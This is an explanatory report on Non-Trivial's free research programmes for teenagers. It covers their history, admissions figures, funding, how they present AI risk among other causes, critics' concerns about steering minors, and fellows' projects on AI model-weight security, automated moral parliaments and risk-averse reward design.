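# AI safety in Non-Trivial's programmes for teenagers, and the routes from there into the field

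## What Non-Trivial is and how its programmes run

Non-Trivial runs free online research programmes for people aged about 14 to 20 who have not yet started university. Participants choose a global problem, such as the risks of advanced AI, and learn how to study it. Those who get far enough spend eight weeks of their summer on a project of their own. Earlier participants have worked on a forecast for dengue fever, a model of how epidemics spread through connected networks and a way of detecting plant diseases.

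The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a philosophy and movement whose followers try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Many of them worry about existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI are two possible examples. Biosecurity is the work of preventing and containing dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Part of it is technical work on how AI systems behave, and the rest is political work on laws, standards and company rules, known as AI governance.

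### From a web course to Leaf Inc.

Peter McIntyre founded Non-Trivial after five years at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He set up the charity's advising, headhunting and job board, according to Non-Trivial's review of 2024. The argument for starting with younger people is that teenagers soon make decisions that narrow their later options, such as what to study at university, and should think about how to make a difference before they do.

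McIntyre began with a free web course in 2022. The first Fellowship, an eight-week project programme, followed that winter. In his launch post, *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, he offered teenagers in the EU and UK a $500 scholarship each, and up to $30,000 in total prizes, for starting a research, policy or entrepreneurial project. They needed no background in effective altruism.

Non-Trivial received over 25,000 applications in the first year of its fellowships, according to *Non-Trivial*, an EA Forum topic page that McIntyre last edited. Only 161 fellows graduated in 2023, and 132 in 2024. Non-Trivial had aimed for 350 in 2024 but cancelled two of its three planned cohorts to make progress on hiring.

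McIntyre is now an adviser. He is also a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he develops new AI governance projects, according to his staff profile, *Peter McIntyre*. Jonah Boucher, a former high-school teacher, is Non-Trivial's chief executive. He was previously managing director of Leaf, which offers five-week online courses for teenagers, including one on the dangers of AI. Leaf had money troubles too. When it set out its plans for 2025, Boucher asked donors for £70,000 and warned that its continued operation was uncertain.

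In early 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial still described formally integrating their courses and research programmes as one future possibility. By the end of that summer, Non-Trivial had moved its operations under Leaf Inc., a US 501(c)(3) charity. The two now share leadership but keep separate programmes. Leaf asks parents for tuition on a sliding scale that goes down to zero, while Non-Trivial is free by default and takes donations.

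### From application to Demo Day

The application is mostly puzzles, with about 25 minutes of brainteasers and then 20 minutes of further problems, according to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, an entry in a third-party directory of student opportunities. The usual age range is 14 to 20, though *Online incubator with mentorship*, a listing with AI-generated text on an effective altruism website, gives 14 to 19.

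A commenter on McIntyre's launch post objected that the puzzles' synonym questions were far easier for native English speakers, and that showing applicants their scores would encourage them to game the test. According to Non-Trivial's *Summer program for high schoolers*, the 2024 sections covered probability, brainteasers and game theory, which sound less dependent on vocabulary.

Non-Trivial now uses a test that SparkWave and Spencer Greenberg developed on a sample of adults. In 2026 the median accepted applicant scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than in any earlier cohort. That figure may be imprecise, because only about one adult in a thousand scores above that level, so even a large sample contains very few people to calibrate the top of the scale. Cheating could also have inflated the scores, but the median still rose in 2026, the first year in which Non-Trivial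 excluded applicants whose dishonesty it had verified.

Successful applicants enter the four-week Research Foundations Program, called the Finalist Program until the end of 2024. Borderless' *Research Foundations Program* describes weekly worksheets, research toolkits, introductory calls and discussions on Discord. Participants learn the basics of research, examine their own values, compare global problems and draft a career plan. Those who finish get a certificate and a book.

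The Fellowship comes next. Fellows produce a finished piece of work, alone or in a team, and a facilitator mentors them individually. They find a project, study the problem in depth, refine the idea, build a proof of concept, improve it in rounds and present the result. For example, a fellow who wants to forecast dengue outbreaks would learn what drives them and where existing forecasts fail. The fellow might then narrow the project to one country and one season, and build a crude predictive model that they could check and improve in the remaining weeks.

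Non-Trivial has put a lot of effort into helping fellows choose a project. In 2024 it rewrote three worksheets on the subject, and fellows' average rating of the worksheets' usefulness rose from 6.8 to 7.8 out of 10. They gave 8.1 to both the Discord community and the question-and-answer sessions with speakers such as the philosopher Peter Singer and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. So contact with other people seems to matter to them at least as much as the written material.

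The eight weeks end with Demo Day, which in 2026 ran from 11 to 13 August. Ahead of it, Non-Trivial's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* invited outsiders with relevant expertise to help score the projects. The scores were to decide who won several $10,000 scholarships and eight topic awards. Partner organisations, some of them AI safety groups, provided the prizes for the topic awards. Since 2024 the scoring rubric has been cause-agnostic, meaning that judges should not favour one problem over another. In 2024 only 18% of projects scored above 8 out of 10, and Non-Trivial set a target of 30% for 2025.

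Payments to ordinary fellows have changed several times. The scholarship was $500 in the first cohort and again in summer 2024, and McIntyre's 2025 edit of the topic page gives $2,000. For 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf report $21,000 in project grants, $42,000 in scholarships for winners and $7,000 in special prizes. Paying each of the 137 fellows $2,000 would have required $274,000, so awards based on projects and scores have apparently replaced the guaranteed payment.

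There has also been a stage beyond the Fellowship. Borderless' *Research Scholars Program* describes this stage as 12 weeks of part-time research, at least 10 hours a week, with one-to-one mentoring from a leading researcher. Non-Trivial planned for about a dozen scholars in 2025. Its figures for 2026 cover only the two main programmes.

### The 2026 intake, stage by stage

All the counts below come from Non-Trivial and Leaf. The percentages follow from them.

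| Stage in 2026 | People | Share of previous stage | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to the Research Foundations Program | 3,823 | | 100% |
| Accepted | 532 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Completed it | 417 | 78.4% | 10.9% |
| Accepted as fellows | 137 | 32.9% | 3.6% |
| Completed a Fellowship project | 125 | 91.2% | 3.3% |

The table can be read as a single funnel only if every fellow came through the Research Foundations Program. Borderless gives that as the rule, and the AI-generated listing also describes the foundations course as "leading into" the Fellowship. But Non-Trivial and Leaf do not break down the 137 fellows by route, so a few may have entered another way. The 32.9% is not an acceptance rate, because some of the 417 may never have wanted a summer project.

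Leaf also referred 43 graduates of its winter course into the 2026 Research Foundations Program. Of these, 20 had not applied to Non-Trivial, and Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23 before they did well at Leaf. If the 532 acceptances include all 43, the acceptance rate for direct applicants was 12.8% rather than 13.9%. The 23 earlier rejections suggest that the application misses some people whom five weeks of coursework would have picked out.

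By far the largest drop in numbers happens at admission. The next largest is between the two programmes, since there were only about a third as many fellows as people who had finished the Research Foundations Program. Most people who start either programme finish it. The Research Foundations Program's completion rate was about seven percentage points higher than in 2025. An even larger share of fellows finish, as one would expect of people who have already completed one course and chosen a longer one.

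Non-Trivial advertises an acceptance rate of 0.75% on its fundraising page. That is close to the rate in its early years, when over 25,000 applications produced 161 graduates (roughly 0.6%), but in 2026 about 3.6% of applicants became fellows. The number of fellows has stayed in the same range, so the rate rose because far fewer people applied. It is unclear why applications fell, or whether Non-Trivial counted them the same way in both periods. Acceptance rates depend heavily on how widely a programme advertises, so the puzzle scores are probably better evidence of participants' ability.

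Running both programmes in 2026 cost about $300,000. That is $2,400 for each of the 125 completed projects, but this figure includes the cost of the Research Foundations Program for everyone who stopped there. It is about $720 for each of the 417 people who finished the introductory programme, but this figure combines people who did only four weeks of worksheets with people who also did a summer of research.

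Neither figure is a full cost, because neither includes the time that volunteer judges and the partners' mentors give. Non-Trivial and Leaf publish no breakdown, so the $300,000 may or may not include the grants and scholarships. It may also leave out work between cohorts. Leaf says that its per-cohort estimates exclude curriculum development, facilitator training, legal costs and insurance. If Non-Trivial does the same, its cost per graduate is higher than reported. In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial said it was seeking about $1 million for core operations in 2026, more than three times the reported cost. Dropping the flat scholarships could explain part of that gap.

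Cost per graduate also cannot show a programme's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it makes compared with what participants would have done otherwise. Teenagers with scores like these would often have done something impressive with their summer anyway.

### Who has paid for it

Until 2025, most of Non-Trivial's known funding came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, and its main partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

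In July 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended £766,380 plus $64,800 (about $1,005,000 in all) for general support. Another $315,894 came in May 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program*. The largest grant, £1,019,088 (about $1,264,691), followed that autumn, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program (October 2023)*.

Open Philanthropy made all three grants under its work on global catastrophic risks, to enlarge the community of people trying to reduce those risks. Good Ventures describes the purpose of the 2022 grant slightly differently, as growing the effective altruism community. Either way, the funder's aim was to recruit people, and the dengue forecasts were incidental. Non-Trivial used to describe its own aims in similar terms. In an early hiring post, it said its mission was to build a community to work on the most pressing problems,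 "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI".

Non-Trivial also received smaller sums from other funders in the same movement. The EA Forum page lists the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in late 2022. *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers*, an entry on the aggregator Longterm Wiki, lists $394,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in October 2024.

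Non-Trivial then lost its main source of funding. In its review of 2024, it announced an "unexpected" funding gap after Good Ventures stopped funding high-school programmes, but gave no reason for the exit. The closest thing to an explanation is a general statement from June 2024, in which Good Ventures said it would leave a handful of sub-causes, amounting to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, because it was spread too thin across so many areas. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and it did not mention high-school programmes. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that the cuts fell where there was "low conviction + highest pain potential". Outreach to minors could plausibly fit that description, but this is a guess, and the high-school exit may have been a separate decision.

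Good Ventures probably didn't stop funding Non-Trivial because of its results. The review quotes Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who wanted to see the programme funded and whose team estimated that it met Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach. Good Ventures also withdrew gradually. Its *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* lists a final award of $916,374 over two years, made in April 2025 and still under catastrophic risks. The four grants total about $3.5 million, and the last runs long enough to have helped pay for the 2026 programmes.

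The new anchor funder, Carina Initiatives, has committed several years of funding, but Non-Trivial and Leaf do not give the amount. Parents' tuition at Leaf could not replace it, since the winter and summer courses of 2026 together cleared only about $29,000 above their direct costs. Carina describes its purpose as building a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, one that sends more children to the frontiers of science and technology. An organisation that picks teenagers by their puzzle scores suits that purpose well. But Carina's stated aim is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and it presumably cares less than Open Philanthropy did whether the teenagers choose AI.

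## How the risks of advanced AI are presented beside other problems

AI was a small part of what Non-Trivial first showed teenagers. *How to (actually) change the world*, the free web course that McIntyre launched in July 2022, opened with seven interactive lessons of 5 to 10 minutes each, none about AI. "You can save lives without medical training" argued that people in any job can save lives by donating. Three other titles suggest a concern that good intentions are easily wasted: "Most attempts to help don't work", "Real impact isn't replaceable" and "How not to throw away your best shot". The remaining lessons were "Making decisions under uncertainty", "Identifying and tackling prejudice" and "We radically improved the world, and could again".

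The quiz questions that early users quoted were about global health and aid. One was whether a malaria charity was likely to be helping the world, and another was whether PlayPumps worked. PlayPumps were roundabouts meant to pump water as children played on them, and they are a standard example of failed aid.

AI came up in a passage on neglected problems. According to the passage, lots of smart people are already trying to cure cancer, but far fewer are trying to prevent an outbreak of a synthetic pathogen or govern advanced AI safely, because those problems are less well known. McIntyre also planned a later lesson on emerging technologies, where AI would have fitted naturally.

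### How the method compares problems

That passage draws on a method that effective altruists use to rank problems. They ask how much harm a problem does (importance), how few people and how little money already go into it (neglectedness), and how far extra work would reduce it (tractability). Grantmakers use the method too. Science Practice's *Defining a good problem* notes that Open Philanthropy looks for the same combination when it chooses focus areas.

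When the harm is uncertain, they work with its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. McIntyre counted expected value among the course's foundational ideas. Related tools were still on the syllabus three years later, when *Non-Trivial is hiring a new CEO* (2025) asked for someone who enjoys teaching opportunity cost, counterfactual reasoning and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities.

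This example is invented, and its numbers do not come from Non-Trivial. One problem is a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. The other is an AI disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill 10 million people. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on either problem would cut its expected deaths by 10%.

| Over ten years | Disease | AI disaster |
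|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |
| People already working on it | 50,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths averted by doubling that number | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths averted per extra person | 10 | 50 |

The disease is 50 times larger, but an extra person does five times as much good on the AI problem because so few people work on it. This result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. If the chance of the disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, the last figure in the AI column falls from 50 to 5, and an extra person does more good working on the disease. The same happens if 2,000 people already work on the AI problem. But many effective altruists also count the future generations that would never exist after an extinction, which can make the AI figure vastly larger.

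Medical statistics can fill in the first column fairly well. Nobody can look up the probability of an AI disaster, so a 16-year-old who does this exercise will probably use an estimate from someone they trust. The choice of whose estimates to use could easily decide the answer, even though the method does not favour AI.

The definition of tractability also affects how problems compare. Christians for Impact's *A Framework For Problem Selection*, a guide from outside Non-Trivial, counts a problem as tractable if definite, evidence-backed interventions exist, and suggests looking for trial data and for theories that experts widely support. Malaria does very well on that test, much better than work to prevent a disaster that has never happened, even if that work is worth doing.

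### An argument about how to introduce AI

Readers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, noticed the problem of trust within days of the course's launch. One disliked the cancer passage because it presented strange problems too abruptly. He suggested asking students to imagine that they were among the first people to notice cancer or to take climate change seriously, and then telling them that problems like that exist today. He thought this would make people more willing to hear about an unfamiliar problem. McIntyre liked the idea and said he would change the text to something similar.

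Another reader liked the new framing but thought it would sound fishy by itself, because cults and scams also tell newcomers that they have rare and important knowledge. He did not think the comparison made the movement wrong, but he advised explaining why its members were confident in these causes when most of the public ignored or doubted them.

His argument was the stronger one. The gentler introduction gets teenagers to agree that overlooked problems exist before they have heard which ones, but that agreement isn't evidence about whether AI is one of them. To judge that, they need the arguments about AI and the best objections to them, and none of the seven lessons aimed to provide these.

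### What Non-Trivial told job applicants, students and donors

McIntyre was blunter with prospective staff. In his October 2023 advertisement for a programme associate, McIntyre (2023) called existential risks "like advanced AI" the most pressing problems, named AI safety and biosecurity as focus areas, and sought someone enthusiastic about reducing existential risks. He repeated the mission statement word for word in a May 2024 advertisement.

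Notices for students presented a softer version. In autumn 2023, a notice in the student directory TeenLife said that previous scholarship recipients had started projects "to make artificial intelligence safe, reduce nuclear threats, and prevent pandemics". A later notice on a scholarship directory, with a deadline of January 2027, lists AI, biosecurity and climate change as examples of the challenges students will work on. Neither notice ranks the problems or mentions existential risk. But all three problems in the 2023 notice are standard examples of existential risks, so students could see what kind of problem Non-Trivial cared about, even if nobody told them that its founder ranked AI first.

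In spring 2024, the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez posted *$500 Scholarship Opportunity*, a notice for students that was almost entirely about AI. Its three example projects were an algorithm one team had created to align AI models (make them behave as people intend), a fellow's proposed way to interpret what happens inside language models, and a classifier for spotting AI-generated artwork. The notice also advertised Non-Trivial's sponsorship of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, and most of the fellows it named had competed in olympiads. AI projects are an obvious choice for attracting young programmers, so the focus on AI may have been ordinary targeting.

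Eight months later, Non-Trivial gave potential donors seven example projects and none was on AI safety. Besides the dengue, epidemic and plant-disease projects, they covered:

- removing aerosols from the stratosphere after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight
- greenhouse gases in industrial production
- a psychological scale for "scout mindset", the habit of trying to see things as they are
- diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from the way people walk

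Non-Trivial had several AI projects to choose from for its fundraising post. The EA Forum topic page on Non-Trivial links to several that fellows had published by then, including a prize-winner on the security of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Non-Trivial had little reason to hide this work, since the post was on the EA Forum, where many readers care about AI risk. It gave each project in the post a different problem label, perhaps just to show its range. Good Ventures was leaving, so Non-Trivial may also have hoped to interest donors whose priorities lay outside catastrophic risks.

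By July 2025, Non-Trivial's advertisement for a new chief executive described its mission as building "a global community of young people solving the world's most pressing problems". The advertisement mentions AI only in McIntyre's explanation that he was leaving to work on AI safety. Similarly, the EA Forum topic page originally described Non-Trivial as a platform for introducing talented teenagers to the core ideas of effective altruism, but now describes it as a fellowship that helps them start impactful research.

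Non-Trivial dropped advanced AI from its stated mission between May 2024 and July 2025. Around then, it also lost Good Ventures' support and internally reviewed how its programmes influence participants, and either could explain the change. McIntyre himself clearly still prioritised AI, given the job he left for.

Application notices and fundraising posts are weak evidence of what the programmes teach, because organisations write them to attract applicants and money. The current worksheets, reading lists and AI materials would be better evidence, but they do not appear to be public. Borderless gives only an outline of the Research Foundations Program, so an outsider can't check how many pages cover AI, whose probability estimates appear on them, or which critics participants read.

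### The review of intellectual autonomy

In 2024 Non-Trivial completed a review of what it calls intellectual autonomy, to make sure that participants form their own views about the ideas in its programmes, particularly those of effective altruism. It then rewrote its worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of effective altruism, and held events and Discord discussions on that criticism. It also changed the prize rubric so that it favours no particular cause.

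Some of the first users of the 2022 course had already complained about something similar. One quiz asked which of two people saves more lives, and a user who picked the first was told "not quite". He argued that the question had no right answer, and that marking his answer wrong used authority to make people accept something they might otherwise hesitate over. Another user said that compulsory quizzes would have put her off when she was younger, because they implied that the teachers knew better and she was there to be judged. McIntyre replied that the quizzes were by far the most popular feature in his interviews with users. Their popularity is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't address the complaint about authority.

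The change to the prize rubric is probably the most important reform, because prize money strongly suggests what the organisers want. In 2023 there had been a separate AI Governance Grand Challenge. The 2026 topic awards again make some of the money depend on the subject, but their sponsors come from animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI safety.

Non-Trivial also tried out question-and-answer sessions with well-known speakers in 2024. Besides Bengio and Singer, fellows could question Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and Rachel Glennerster, an economist who studies global poverty. Bengio shared the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI and has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn about its dangers. Non-Trivial put his name and Singer's in the title of that year's call for applications. Two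 of the four speakers, Bengio and Clifford, had a close connection to AI risk. That is a large share for one problem among many, but Singer and Glennerster are among the best advocates for the world's poorest people. None of the four is known mainly as a critic of effective altruism.

One member of the July 2024 cohort has published an account of the fellowship, which began with lessons on rationality and effective altruism. The fellow then chose biosecurity because of the COVID-19 pandemic and an interest in public health, found that few laws seemed to cover private biological laboratories, and proposed regulating them. The fellow thanked the facilitators for encouraging them to explore the subject in depth.

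At least one fellow heard the movement's ideas and chose biosecurity instead of AI, for reasons that sound like their own. But biosecurity is also near the top of the movement's list of priorities. A fellow who took the same lessons and chose a problem such as local housing would be stronger evidence of independence.

### Whether teenagers are being steered

Critics of this kind of outreach usually object that minors are too easy to persuade. *Joey's quick takes* opposes nearly all effective altruist outreach to people under 20. To Joey, it felt like targeting the young and naive, which a movement with good ideas shouldn't need to do. He also thought that teenagers are so far from doing useful work that many will lose interest first. He admitted that his own experience was at odds with this view, since he found the movement in his early twenties and would have benefited from hearing about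 it sooner.

*Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, a 2020 post in favour of such outreach, has given critics some of their best material. It argued that earlier attempts in schools had failed because they were short and reached unselected audiences. It recommended finding groups with unusually many promising students and working with them for weeks or months, which is close to what Non-Trivial went on to do. One benefit it listed was that younger people "might be easier to convert", because they have lower standards for whether a recruiter is knowledgeable or interesting.

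Several commenters hated the word "convert". One preferred to give people information that helps them make better decisions by their own standards. The reason attached to the word matters more than the word itself. If teenagers are easier to persuade because they are worse at judging who knows what they're talking about, persuading them is weak evidence that the ideas are right.

The same post acknowledged risks specific to AI. Thinking about AI risk sometimes disorients people, and the young may be more vulnerable to this. Some people also stop doing mathematics for fun because they feel they should be learning about AI safety, and may become worse thinkers.

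A critic who names Non-Trivial and Leaf makes a related complaint in *The Road You Might Want To Take*. He found effective altruism when he was unsure what to do after school, and joining a community of people doing something that mattered seemed an obvious choice. He wishes people had discussed his worldview with him less prescriptively, which might have been better for his mental health, and he thinks discussions of AI safety probably made things worse. He calls the danger "passive prescriptivism", where teenagers can adopt a belief without being told to because everyone they admire already holds it.

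He says his evidence is largely anecdotal, and he was describing the movement rather than a Non-Trivial course. He praised Non-Trivial's website for explaining its motives and its relationship with effective altruism. Boucher replied that Leaf and Non-Trivial were already thinking about these issues and offered to talk.

*Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people*, which is mainly about university students, raises a similar worry that young people can come to depend on the movement for their friends, career and sense of purpose, and then find it very hard to leave. In *Interviews with former EA teens*, one woman who met these ideas at 16 recalled that they gave her a moral structure while she struggled to work out who she wanted to be. Her account could describe a good influence, the dependence that worries critics, or some of both.

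Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes the harshest version of the charge, accusing the movement of deceiving people by drawing them in with global poverty and then moving them on to AI doom. The 2022 course roughly follows that pattern, with malaria in the quizzes and emerging technologies planned for later. The accusation fits the Fellowship badly, because its notices for students feature AI prominently. A teenager who answered the notice in Puerto Rico would have had little reason to be surprised by AI safety.

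There is better evidence of influence than of deception. One winner from the summer of 2023 commented under McIntyre's job advertisement that they had been interested in cybersecurity and finance but now planned to work on AI safety, or whatever else was high-impact and fun, and they were delighted about the change. Education is supposed to let people change their plans, including after eight weeks of study, so the change alone doesn't show whether anyone pushed too hard.

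Non-Trivial has responded to this mainly through its 2024 review and the changes that followed. Non-Trivial also made autonomy a goal for 2025, and planned to ask participants that year how far they agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research", but had not yet set a target score. The results that Non-Trivial and Leaf published for 2026 include satisfaction, likelihood to recommend and value for time, but no score for this question.

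Even a high score would be hard to interpret, because people who have been steered skilfully also feel that they chose freely. A commenter on the 2020 post pointed out that good students work hard to make authority figures like them, so they may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. This is likely to be common in a programme that selects some of the best puzzle-solvers in the world and offers them prizes.

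For 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf also report an excellent safety record in the Research Foundations Program, with no reports of harm from content, ideology or personal interactions on either the feedback form or an anonymous one. This is encouraging but limited evidence. If all 417 people who finished had answered and none reported harm, the true rate of reportable harm would probably be below about 0.7%. But if only one in ten people harmed would report it, the rate could be as high as 7%. The 115 people who were accepted but did not finish may also have been less likely to fill in a form. The statement does not cover the longer Fellowship, and the harms that critics describe, such as a narrowed social life or a career chosen too early, would take years to appear.

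A better test would be to ask participants, before the first worksheet and again at the end, which problem they would work on. If many switched to AI, that could still mean the arguments were good, so Non-Trivial would also need to check whether participants who rejected those arguments got as much of the facilitators' time as the others and scored as well at Demo Day.

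## What participants have produced on AI

The best-documented AI project by fellows is *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, a policy proposal on computer security written by Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies in summer 2023. It argues that AI companies should borrow the security practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team won the Fellowship's main prize and its AI Governance Grand Challenge, worth $17,000 in total.

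The challenge seems to have asked entrants to take an existing policy idea and work out how it would operate. Many of the proposal's headings read like answers to set questions, such as who the policy applies to, who enforces it and how policymakers would measure whether it worked. The brief pointed to two policy papers: *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which was then Non-Trivial's main funder, and a survey by Schuett and colleagues of what experts consider best practice in AI safety and governance. The team picked information security requirements from the list, and security standards and "military-grade information security" from the survey.

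### The case for guarding model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company may spend a fortune on computing power to find good values for them, but copying them costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A thief leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and has no way to get the copy back.

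Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief could undo that training and publish the altered model. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues worried that terrorists would use such a model to help design biological or chemical weapons, and that a sudden spread of powerful AI would disrupt the economy.

They also argued that theft would intensify the race to build better models. If a leading company's best model is stolen, the company loses its lead, and every developer has to move faster and spend less on safety. This is plausible, but theft could instead slow the race, because a company that expects rivals to steal its next model has less reason to pay for training it. This is the usual economic argument for protecting inventions.

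The proposal divides the ways of losing a model into four kinds:

- **Accident:** someone leaks information by mistake, for instance by putting a file in the wrong folder.
- **System:** a flaw in the design leaks information continuously.
- **Insider:** someone with authorised access deliberately breaches security.
- **Attack:** an outsider steals the model, or tampers with the data or algorithms behind it.

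These categories overlap in practice, since a foreign government could bribe an employee or exploit a design flaw. But the division is useful because a defence against one kind can be worthless against another. Strong encryption, for example, does little to stop an employee who holds the key.

One practice the team wanted to borrow from nuclear security was two-party control, which requires a second authorised person to approve certain sensitive actions. If AI companies applied this rule to copying model weights, a disgruntled employee acting alone could not steal a model, nor could a hacker who had stolen one employee's password, though two colluding employees still could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had recommended the practice for AI that same summer.

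Other borrowed practices fit AI less well. Air-gapping, which means cutting a system off from outside networks, might work while a company trains a model, but a chatbot has to answer its users over the internet. The team saw this difficulty and left open whether air-gapping should apply after release. For staff, they suggested moving from basic screening to something like the US military's reliability programme for people who handle nuclear weapons.

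### Whom the standard would cover, and when

The team named six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Within each, the rules would apply only to the people and systems involved with frontier models, to keep costs down. They proposed four stages:

1. By 2025, a survey of AI companies' security and a report recommending improvements.
2. By the end of 2025, voluntary adoption of specific advanced practices by three companies, which would check their own compliance.
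3. By 2027, a voluntary commitment by the whole industry to a set of practices.
4. By 2030, requirements that governments enforce.

They put voluntary adoption first because it is faster than legislation. They didn't expect it to be enough, since a company that skimps on security can spend the savings on getting ahead of its competitors. The order is sensible, and the proposal is specific enough for an outsider to check whether the targets were met.

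The choice of companies is weaker. Meta had publicly released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, and no security standard can protect weights that their owner gives away. The team excluded a seventh company, Inflection, by classing its chatbot Pi as narrow AI, which they defined as a model trained for one specific task, although Pi could hold a conversation about nearly anything. The team also suggested using a company's valuation to estimate how valuable its models are to attackers. By that measure, Amazon's models would have been a far better target in 2023 than OpenAI's, because Amazon's valuation also reflects its huge retail business.

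Success would also be hard to measure. The team wanted companies to report both successful and failed attacks to policymakers in confidence. But a rise in reported attacks could mean either that security had got worse or that companies had got better at noticing intruders, and thefts that nobody noticed would go unreported.

The authors wanted the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to take over inspections eventually, but they called this the result of "a shallow investigation" and had not checked how well CISA's existing assessments work. They also wanted the government to classify machine learning models as critical infrastructure, but admitted that they had not looked deeply into what that would entail. The plan relies most on the state for these two proposals, so its last stage is much less developed than the first three.

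### What became of the plan

The team never carried out the survey planned as the first stage. When they posted the proposal on the EA Forum in January 2024, they said they had lacked the free time and did not plan to do it in the next year. Many of the proposal's details had also become outdated within five months, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published new safety policies. The team still considered the 2027 and 2030 targets useful, and thought the targets might be too conservative.

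Companies did move in roughly the direction of the second and third stages. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all six on the team's list, promised to invest in safeguards for unreleased weights, a much vaguer commitment than the set of practices the team wanted. By the target date, two of the six had also publicly described two-party control, the best-known practice. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it required several people to approve access to weights, and Anthropic adopted a similar rule in May 2025 as part of a stricter security standard. Anthropic said this standard was not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, whom the fellows worried about most. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a third company had adopted two-party control privately.

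Governments moved faster than the proposal assumed. The European Union's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general models since August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the earliest date for the European Commission to enforce this. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. The team had expected Congress to act first and other countries to follow. Both laws largely let companies choose their own security practices, so they only partly meet the 2030 target. The proposal was one of many calls for better security in 2023 and does not appear to have influenced either law.

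### Moral parliaments and cautious robots

Two other AI projects from 2023 were technical. In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) asked how a language model should answer a moral question when moral theories disagree. They adapted the moral parliament, an idea from philosophy in which delegates for different theories negotiate and then vote.

Each delegate in their design consists of three AI models. A generator drafts an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier edits the other delegates' drafts, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. Suppose the question is how 20 people stranded on an island should share their food. The deontologist, which judges actions by duties and rights, proposes equal shares. The utilitarian, which favours the best overall consequences, proposes giving more to the most productive, and the virtue ethicist proposes giving to the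 needy. The other two delegates then edit each draft in turn. The evaluators score the three finished answers, and the system weights each score by the designers' confidence in that evaluator's theory and selects the answer with the highest total.

A modifier could abandon its theory to satisfy the others, so the team gave it a bonus for a winning answer only if its own evaluator also scored that answer above a threshold.

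They had no time to test the bargaining, so they tested the evaluators alone. They showed Claude, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers and the team's three scores for each, one per theory. Then they asked for three scores on each of 20 new questions. For comparison, the same chatbots gave one overall score per question without having seen the examples. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the team's scores, which the last two columns convert into a typical error per score.

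| Chatbot | Total error, one score | Total error, three scores | Typical error, one score | Typical error, three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Total error fell by an average of 57.3%, which Ouwerx and colleagues called strong evidence that evaluators with several scores are more aligned with human ethics. The comparison can't support that, because the version with three scores had 40 worked examples and the other version had none.

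A single score also cannot match three different ones. One test answer says that lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody, and the team scored it 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best single score, about 0.63, still produces an error of 0.45 on that question alone. So the experiment shows that chatbots can roughly imitate three sets of moral scores after seeing examples, but not whether the delegates would reach good compromises, which was the original part of the idea.

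*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses the problem that designers often specify an AI's goal badly. An AI is usually trained to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. If the formula leaves something out, the AI may do well in training but behave badly somewhere new.

The project simulates a robot on a grid of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell has several features, and its reward is the sum of those features multiplied by their weights. The right weights are unknown, so the program starts by treating every candidate set as equally likely. It then presents a query about which of five reward functions leads to the best behaviour, and uses the answer to update the probabilities. Earlier researchers had done this in one training environment. Liampas asked about several at once, since a new environment can reveal preferences that the first one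 never tested.

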